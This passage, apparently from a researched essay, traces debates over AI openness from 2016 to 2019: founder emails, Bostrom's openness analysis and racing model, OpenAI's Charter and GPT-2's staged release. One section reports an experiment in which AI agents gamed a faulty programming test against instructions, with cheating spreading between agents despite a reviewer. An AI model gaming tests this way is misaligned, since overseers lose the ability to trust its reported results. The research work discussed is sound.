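Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case he was happy for OpenAI to share its results, which he called a potentially fantastic public good, but he complained that OpenAI drew money and talent away from long-term safety research. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, and it was larger than the funder's recent grants to four safety organisations combined.

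Hoffman assumes that DeepMind would have used a comfortable lead in the race to be careful. Musk feared that it would use the lead to take control, and Hoffman did not weigh that danger against the danger of haste. It is also doubtful that published results mainly help newcomers. In February 2018 Musk forwarded Sutskever and Brockman an email that he called "exactly right" (transcribed by the GitHub user sdan, 2024). Its writer argued that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and use it at scale, while advances in algorithms were "inert" without that scale. The writer added that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by continuing to do its research in the open. If this is right, fewer new rivals would catch up with the leader than Hoffman feared.

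### The emails of 2 January 2016

OpenAI's founders were discussing Alexander's essay long before Hibbard or Hoffman wrote about it. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious ones and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

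Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the essay's argument accurately enough, writing that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute this, and wrote that it would be sensible to "start being less open" as AI drew nearer. He took the laboratory's name to mean that everyone would share in AI's benefits, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that OpenAI should certainly share everything in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

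Five minutes later Musk replied, "Yup". Nobody in the published thread offered the counter-arguments that Hassabis had asked for.

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director expected the laboratory to become less open, and one of its two co-chairs agreed. This was a plan to reverse course, though not a formal decision. The whole exchange took under an hour, and the thread contains no answer from Altman or Brockman. The plan was also broader than the rule Altman had proposed in November, since his rule covered only technology that might endanger humanity and Sutskever was talking about the science as a whole.

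OpenAI did not announce the plan, but it gave hints. In the Reddit session that same month, Sutskever explained the word "Open" in almost the same way, and Brockman said that safety would come first in a conflict. According to Futurism, Brockman also promised that OpenAI would be "open and transparent about any changes in approach", unless that itself seemed unsafe. In March a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote in a draft answer, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be in the longer term, for example if a technology was potentially dangerous. Anyone who followed these statements closely would have known that OpenAI might one day withhold something, but not that its research director already expected it to, or that he privately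 justified its present openness by the need to hire.

Sutskever's reading of "Open" also gives up most of the argument for distributing power. OpenAI would stop sharing the science as AI approached, just when sharing began to matter, and other people would receive the benefits but not the means to build their own AI. OpenAI would then be Alexander's Dr. Good, a careful group that works in private and asks to be trusted. The safeguard against abuse would have to come from how that group governs itself, and Sutskever seems to have understood this. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he told Musk in September 2017 that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" of the kind Musk feared from Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

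The plan did not fully answer Alexander. Sutskever did not say how OpenAI would know that it was getting close, or who would decide. As Hoffman pointed out, no one knows exactly which research will lead to general intelligence, so a laboratory can publish the crucial idea years before anyone recognises its importance. A hard takeoff would make this worse because it would come with little warning. Becoming less open later does protect the final steps, which may be worth a lot if those steps are the hardest.

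The public learned of the exchange in stages. OpenAI released it in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit, but masked the name of the person who had written to him. The main text of its post quoted Sutskever's words about not sharing the science but left out the remark about recruitment that followed, which appeared only in the full emails attached. Hassabis's name came out through the trial in 2026, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) printed the thread with it that August. The warning had come from the head of the laboratory that OpenAI's founders most feared and which, by Altman's account, was then trying to hire their staff. Hassabis had an interest in making OpenAI's main attraction look irresponsible, though he also stood to gain from reading whatever it published. Sutskever accepted the argument even though he had good reason to be suspicious of a rival.

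### DeepMind's later practice

Hassabis's own laboratory, DeepMind, was not closed. In March 2016 Hibbard held it up as a model because it was making its "amazing work open source". In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with a free database of predictions. At first it withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, which it described in a journal in May 2024, but after many scientists protested, it released the code that November for non-commercial use. Hassabis had by then founded Isomorphic, which uses AI to design drugs, so he had an obvious commercial reason to keep AlphaFold 3 from competitors.

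Google DeepMind, as the laboratory has been called since 2023, similarly lets anyone download the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps those of Gemini, its most capable line, on Google's servers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had begun holding back papers on generative AI that it considered strategic, some for six months, to avoid helping its competitors. Hassabis was in charge throughout this period and remained chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*).

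## Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness, 2016 to 2017

Alexander had compared how bad the possible outcomes were, but not how much publishing would change their likelihood. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took up that question in a technical report in 2016, and the journal Global Policy published the final version in May 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the subject and called his conclusions tentative. He thanked DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their comments. His main worry was much like the one Hassabis had raised with Musk that January, but the acknowledgments don't show who influenced whom.

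By default, Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He favoured almost any form of it in the short term. Copying software costs next to nothing, so publishing lets more people use existing techniques, and he expected most of the uses to be beneficial. He was less sure about the period after that, when someone has to pay for new research, because a company that cannot keep an idea to itself may earn less from it and so invest less. He thought a law or custom requiring openness could speed up progress or slow it down, but a single laboratory opening its basic research by choice would probably speed it up a little.

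Most of the paper concerns how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem in the long term. Bostrom considered three ways it might do so: openness could speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and involve more outsiders in the work.

### Faster progress and outside help

Whether it is good for advanced AI to arrive sooner depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a lot from even a slightly earlier arrival if AI greatly reduced death rates. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding extinction, and will want time to prepare. Bostrom reasoned that safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. But one reason to want advanced AI early is that it might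 protect humanity from engineered diseases or nuclear war. He gave these considerations little weight because he did not expect somewhat more openness to change the arrival date much.

Bostrom gave more weight to the common argument that openness lets outsiders help make a system safer. Openness also lets them make it more powerful, so it helps only if their work improves safety more than power. He suggested two reasons why it might. First, developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they constantly get objective feedback on what a system can do and much less on how it might fail. Outsiders can correct that optimism. Second, outsiders have less money at stake than insiders, so they may put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone.

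This version of the many-eyes argument is more demanding than Raymond's, because outsiders must do more than find faults. Bostrom added that the point about motives would be reversed for an exceptionally altruistic laboratory, because outsiders might dilute its focus on safety. He warned in a note that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

Outsiders can also prepare better if they know what AI can do and what its developers plan. Developers can tell them this without publishing any code. Sharing this information would help a government see when and where to take over a leading project, whereas publishing the code would leave the government less to take over. Bostrom thought more foresight was probably good on balance, though he was unsure about nationalisation.

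### The six-month safety fix

Bostrom worried most that openness would make the AI race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. He considered a case in which part of the control mechanism can only be built once the rest of the AI is finished, and takes six months to design, build and test.

If the nearest rival is two years behind, the leader can spend six months on safety and still finish first. If the leader has published its methods and the rival is only six weeks behind, the same work loses the leader its place, perhaps to someone who will skip it. Having more rivals within reach makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait. A safety measure that makes the AI less effective has the same problem. Bostrom's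 example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could use without being overtaken.

Alexander had made a similar argument with his example of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. The six-month example shows more clearly what a lead is for and what the argument depends on. A narrow lead matters less if researchers can do most of the control work in advance, on weaker systems, or if the leader would have spent its extra time making the AI stronger.

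On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thought it also makes a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a world government that represents many people. He thought humanity might need one if some technology favours attack over defence. For example, if a devastating microorganism becomes cheap to engineer and very expensive to protect against, somebody in a world of many independent powers will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose.

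Bostrom accepted the factual part of the power-distribution argument but doubted that the result would be safer. He judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall if the main goal is to avoid extinction. He thought a closer race was easier to defend if people alive today come first, because each of them would be more likely to share in the benefits.

### The racing model

Bostrom had already helped to work out the mathematics of such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with these definitions:

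- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

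Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has an advantage of d and chooses safety level s. To win, the follower has to drop its own safety level to just below s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

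| Leader's advantage (d) | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

If the leader's advantage is 0.5, the follower would have to give up half of all possible precautions to catch up. If the teams are as hostile as possible and publishing cuts the advantage from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. Suppose instead that nobody publishes, but the leader promises to share the benefits and the follower believes it enough for hostility to fall to 0.5. With an advantage of 0.5, the leader can then take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. With an advantage of 0.1, the same promise only reduces the risk from 90% to 80%.

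Openness could reduce both hostility and the leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing discoveries as one way to reduce hostility, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But they did not model how sharing affects the lead, and in their formula only the ratio of the lead (d) to hostility (e) matters. If publishing cuts the lead to a fifth, hostility must also fall to a fifth to keep the risk the same. That is a large drop to expect from goodwill, so the model supports promises about benefits more than publishing methods.

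The danger also grows with the number of teams, since the best two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hostility is at its maximum, the formulas give an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Knowing capabilities also increases the risk, which is 50% for two teams if neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. Bostrom cited this result as a reason for caution about publishing capabilities, even when the information doesn't help anyone to build AI.

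These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure d or e for real laboratories. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that safety precautions always slow development.

### What later research adds

In the 2013 model each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't watch a rival and respond, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) pointed out in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model two firms keep developing until they decide to stop, and a disaster would ruin both. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If they can observe each other perfectly, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm may then wait for its rival to stop first.

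The same economists found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their internal capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. These results make openness about capabilities look better than it did in 2013. They don't support publishing methods, since a firm can disclose its capabilities without revealing how it achieved them.

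Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, did find a case for publishing methods, which reverses the closer-race argument. If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, none can get ahead by working faster. Each also bears the full risk its research adds, because that research advances everyone's AI. The laboratories therefore slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In an illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the joint pace, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

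Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario. At the joint pace, the laboratories would devote only 0.06% of their computing power to making AI more capable. The model is clearly not meant as a prediction. Gan also wrote that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. Another problem is that the model gives every laboratory the same amount of computing power, when in fact the amounts differ.

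In the 2013 model, a team can still win by cutting corners, so the risk is highest when no team has a lead. Gan's laboratories are safest when none can get a lead, because they share everything and have nothing left to win. Partial openness may therefore be the worst arrangement, since laboratories share enough to stay close but keep back enough to compete. The big companies were in roughly that position in 2015, as was OpenAI once it planned to become less open later.

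In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races by pairing them in a game where a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Both preregistered predictions, about the level of risk and the players' attitudes to it, failed. In a later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less robust. The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's haste encourages another's, but it does not test Bostrom's whole argument, because it did not compare close races with loose ones and the setbacks hurt only the person who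 took the risk.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

Altman had expected that a large number of AIs would keep the occasional bad one in check. Bostrom called this "quite problematic as an argument for openness", because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve human interests. He compared this hope to an earlier hominid species relying on rivalry between modern humans to protect it. That rivalry did little for the earlier species' long-term prospects.

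Bostrom also saw a danger that AIs built from the same published code would share its flaws, so control of them all might fail in the same way. But open development may increase the number of developers, so he thought its net effect on the diversity of AIs was unclear. Different designs would not remove every danger, because systems can also interact in unexpected ways. In the Flash Crash of 2010, such interactions between fairly simple trading programs sent American share prices plunging.

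Bostrom tried to construct a version of the counterbalance argument that works. In this version, a shared design might be harmless as long as owners give their AIs different goals. No AI could then seize control, and all of them would have to compete for human customers, as companies do. He thought this would still require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which tried to survive by siding with whichever great power was winning.

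There is now direct evidence that AI models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Bostrom was therefore right that shared designs lead to shared errors, but separate development offers less protection than one might hope. However, picking the same wrong answer in a test is very different from escaping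 human control in the same way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) seems more relevant at first because it deals with misconduct. Vaid gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

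This is only indirect evidence for Bostrom's objection. He worried that AIs with the same design would go wrong separately for the same reason. In these experiments the cheating spread because agents saw it, and the same model rarely cheated when it worked alone. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and Vaid did not compare teams of copies with mixed teams, so nobody can tell how much their common design contributed. When Vaid tried other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests variety can help, but Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

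Another experiment is more relevant to Altman's hope. An agent running the same OpenAI model as its teammates reviewed their work and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing their design did not stop it from recognising misconduct. But it failed to contain the cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 still cheated, although the reviewer's rejection was nearly always in the record.

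### A promise that can be withdrawn

Bostrom thought the commitment argument was a real point in favour of openness, because developers who trust a promise to share AI's benefits have less reason to rush and can cooperate more easily. In the racing model, this means lower enmity (e) between teams. Openness today might help create that trust by establishing a custom of sharing or binding a developer to promises it cannot easily escape.

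Bostrom also argued that if dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so publishing it won't make the race much closer then. A laboratory could therefore be open at first, enjoy the near-term benefits, and become closed as the danger approaches. Sutskever had privately proposed much the same plan in January 2016.

But if a laboratory can close later, Bostrom wrote, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI", so its rivals have no reason to count on it. Reversible openness also does little to prevent a monopoly, since the laboratory can stop sharing just when a monopoly becomes possible. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's original case, because a laboratory can secure the main long-term benefits of openness only by giving up the option of closing, and staying open to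 the end makes the race closer. Bostrom still thought early openness could be worthwhile because it has smaller drawbacks than late openness. In a note, he mentioned that it may be easier to open up later than to close, which is a reason to start closed instead.

A developer can promise to share benefits without publishing its methods. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in one another, run joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate or ask a neutral third party to monitor their progress. Shareholdings seem especially promising, because a company that owns part of its rival earns money when the rival wins. In the model, they reduce hostility without changing the leader's lead. Such arrangements require rivals to trust a contract, and competition authorities may object to them.

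### Who gains when everyone has the algorithms

Bostrom argued that if methods are published and everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and perhaps data too. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and power more closely, because money buys computers and governments can control them to some extent. He presented this as a possible attraction, because one company might make a crucial discovery by luck but was less likely to get hold of most of the world's computing power. He called that power fairly widely distributed. The description fits 2026 less well, because a handful of companies now run the largest data centres.

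Openness also helps small groups if what they lack is ideas. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately unrealistic model in which building AI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within some period. A team of ten has about a 65% chance of finding each. If both work in secret and need all three, the team has about a 28% chance of success and the lone researcher has 0.1%. If two of the ideas are already public, the chances are 65% and 10%, so the team's advantage falls from a factor of almost 280 to six or seven.

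### Which parts to open

Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. He thought it "unambiguously good" to share safety techniques, provided that this doesn't reveal too much about the rest of the system. He also welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance, because it helps projects whose aims many people support and may build trust between rivals. He had mixed views on publishing capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He favoured publishing science and source code in the near term but doubted that it would still be wise near the end of the race. He treated data much like code, with the added problem of privacy.

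*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute that August, built on the first version of Bostrom's paper. (In mathematics, a "clopen" set is both closed and open.) Krakovna divided information about AI into strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. She accepted Bostrom's view that strategic openness is probably beneficial, and examined technical openness more closely.

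Krakovna considered papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. Researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from its paper. She repeated her warning against releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, and added that the program would be difficult to shut down. Today this warning applies mainly to weights, because a trained model's code does very little without them. But she also opposed withholding all code, since researchers need to check one another's results and want recognition for their work.

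Her most original suggestion was to publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then see what the AI was trying to achieve, and judge whether that matched society's values, without being able to build it. The idea works best when someone has written the system's goal in a readable form. It is harder to apply to a language model, which learns most of its behaviour from examples, so the public would learn only part of what they want to know from a published objective.

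Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines about what to share, and saw little downside in trying. She admitted that it is hard to check how much a company shares, or to make it share more. Such guidelines could establish good habits, but they would reassure a nervous rival little more than the reversible openness that Bostrom had criticised.

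## OpenAI's Charter and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

In June 2017, a month after the final version of Bostrom's paper appeared, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within one or two months. Sixteen months earlier, he had told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than ideas. The emails, which OpenAI (2024) later published, show what changed his mind and how OpenAI came to want things that were hard to reconcile with its reasons for openness.

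### Computing power and China

A laboratory can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to big experiments. In the past, he wrote, a large cluster let Google run more experiments than a university but not bigger ones, so the university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, and a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. OpenAI had seen this in its work on the video game Dota 2, where adding processors kept improving the result.

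Sutskever wrote on 12 July that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but expected researchers to find them if they had enough computing power. He guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", and wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's new chips.

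OpenAI had been looking for cheap computing for some time. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include draft terms from September 2016 under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. But Sutskever now had in mind sums far beyond what a few donors could easily give.

If Sutskever was right about hardware, publishing methods would mostly help whoever owned the most computers, as Bostrom had also argued. This seriously weakened both the power-distribution and counterbalance arguments. An organisation that wants to spread power also would not normally try to keep the best chips to itself. Sutskever could have replied that OpenAI had to lead to share the benefits later, but that is an argument for trusting OpenAI rather than for publishing its methods.

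Needing investors to pay for hardware also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish less, since investors expect a return and a company that gives away its methods has less to sell. This makes it harder to tell how much of OpenAI's caution about publishing from 2017 onwards came from concern for safety.

On 21 July, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to match American AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. In 2015 he had mostly feared that one company would control AI. Publishing looks much worse if the main worry is a rival state, because that state can use published research without having to steal it.

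The remark is less decisive than it seems, however. Spies can also steal from a secretive laboratory, and Brockman took "course" to mean OpenAI's legal structure. In his reply he agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some later date, which he marked with two question marks. Nobody in the published part of the exchange proposed withholding research, though a government project would have been very different from giving AI to everybody.

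### What the Charter changed

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and in April OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead.

OpenAI had promised in 2015 that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, but in the Charter it predicted that they would publish less. This was not yet a rule, because OpenAI did not explain what would count as a security concern or who would decide. It gave only safety and security as reasons. Elsewhere in the Charter, it wrote that it would need "substantial resources" and had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Both are reasons for a laboratory to keep its methods private, but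 OpenAI did not connect either of them with publishing.

OpenAI also changed what it wanted to distribute. In its 2015 announcement, it wanted AI itself to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", whereas a heading in the Charter is "Broadly distributed benefits". In January 2016, Sutskever had privately explained the word "Open" as sharing the benefits of AI, and this became official policy 27 months later. Outsiders could now at least see where OpenAI was heading, as Brockman had promised on Reddit.

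The Charter has its own version of the commitment argument, which doesn't depend on publishing methods. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Bostrom had hoped for promises of this kind. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a nervous competitor could not have relied much on the promise.

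### Advice on publishing from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

The Charter did not include a procedure for deciding what to withhold. Two months earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had described some possible procedures. The report, which had three OpenAI employees among its 26 authors, examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use the AI of the next five years. It did not recommend secrecy, but it called on researchers to study alternatives to publishing everything by default.

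"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, discussed several alternatives to full openness. Researchers could assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, at least in sensitive areas such as digital security. Developers could offer "central access", in which customers use a system on its owner's servers without seeing how it works. They could also share some results only with organisations that met certain standards of security and ethics. Biologists and computer security researchers already had rules of this kind, and Brundage and colleagues thought AI researchers could learn from them.

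*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the system. This makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and hinders legitimate users. The report argued that restrictions on code were unlikely to stop determined, well-funded attackers, who could turn to espionage, but were more likely to work against less capable ones.

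They also warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" to reduce openness more than necessary when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. They said that anyone who restricted publication should publicly explain why, so that others could evaluate the reasons. This was good advice, and it was relevant to OpenAI given its private emails about its hardware advantage, which outsiders would not see for years.

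### GPT-2 and its four stages

OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could extend a sentence or two into several fairly coherent paragraphs. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

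*Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. The announcement quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less. Its seven authors included Sutskever and three people who had worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew some researchers could reproduce the model but hoped few would at first, leaving time for discussion.

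These fears were quite different from those of Alexander and Hassabis, because GPT-2 was never going to escape human control or help anyone seize power. OpenAI was worried about ordinary people with bad intentions, who were small versions of Levy's Dr. Evil. Altman had expected well-meaning users with their own AIs to contain such people, but OpenAI did not rely on that in 2019.

In May 2019, OpenAI said it would release GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smaller versions, and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It would also give the larger versions to selected partners.

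| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large samples of text from all four versions, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Report on the first six months, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The associated code |

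The last date comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site. (OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would. The Cornell researchers later compared versions of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. Readers gave 6.07 to the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project. The final stage doubled the model's size but made its text only slightly more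 convincing, so the models already public by August posed most of this particular risk.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist extremists. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists with some technical skill could do the same, but not that any wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

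Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. It thought a useful detector would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but existing ones reached only the low to mid 90s, and did worse after someone had fine-tuned the model. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and a model wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it would also flag 49,500 genuine posts, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be genuine. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 fakes and flag 990 genuine posts.

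With the final release in November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no instances of anyone doing it. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

This is reassuring about GPT-2, but it is weak evidence that the staged release prevented any misuse, because no developer had released a comparable model all at once. The delay may have discouraged spammers, or they may never have wanted a model that made errors such as describing fires burning under water. State propaganda agencies would also have been unlikely to discuss their methods where OpenAI could see them. OpenAI was also judging the full model largely from its smaller versions, since the full model was not yet public during the nine months of observation.

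### How long others took to catch up

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. Several developers chose not to publish their large models. Hugging Face held back the large version of a conversational model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student who had built his own GPT-2, also decided not to release it. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2.

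Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, at Brown University and released its weights before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan and Cohen, who were master's students, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and they wanted to show that it wasn't.

OpenAI's head start on the full model had therefore lasted a little over six months. The episode supports part of Alexander's argument, because one team that disagreed was enough to undo the restraint of all the others. But the Brown students had thought about the risk and considered it small, so they were not careless in his sense. When many groups can each decide whether to release something, the least worried group effectively decides for everyone.

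Withholding a model also becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper. Karpathy calculated in January 2026 that training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019, and he could now train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73 (Willison, 2026). That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of training can't stop others from reproducing a withheld model for long, unless the newest models become more expensive just as quickly. They have, but the short lead of closed models over open-weight ones suggests that the rising cost has not delayed others much longer.

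### The quarrel over the decision

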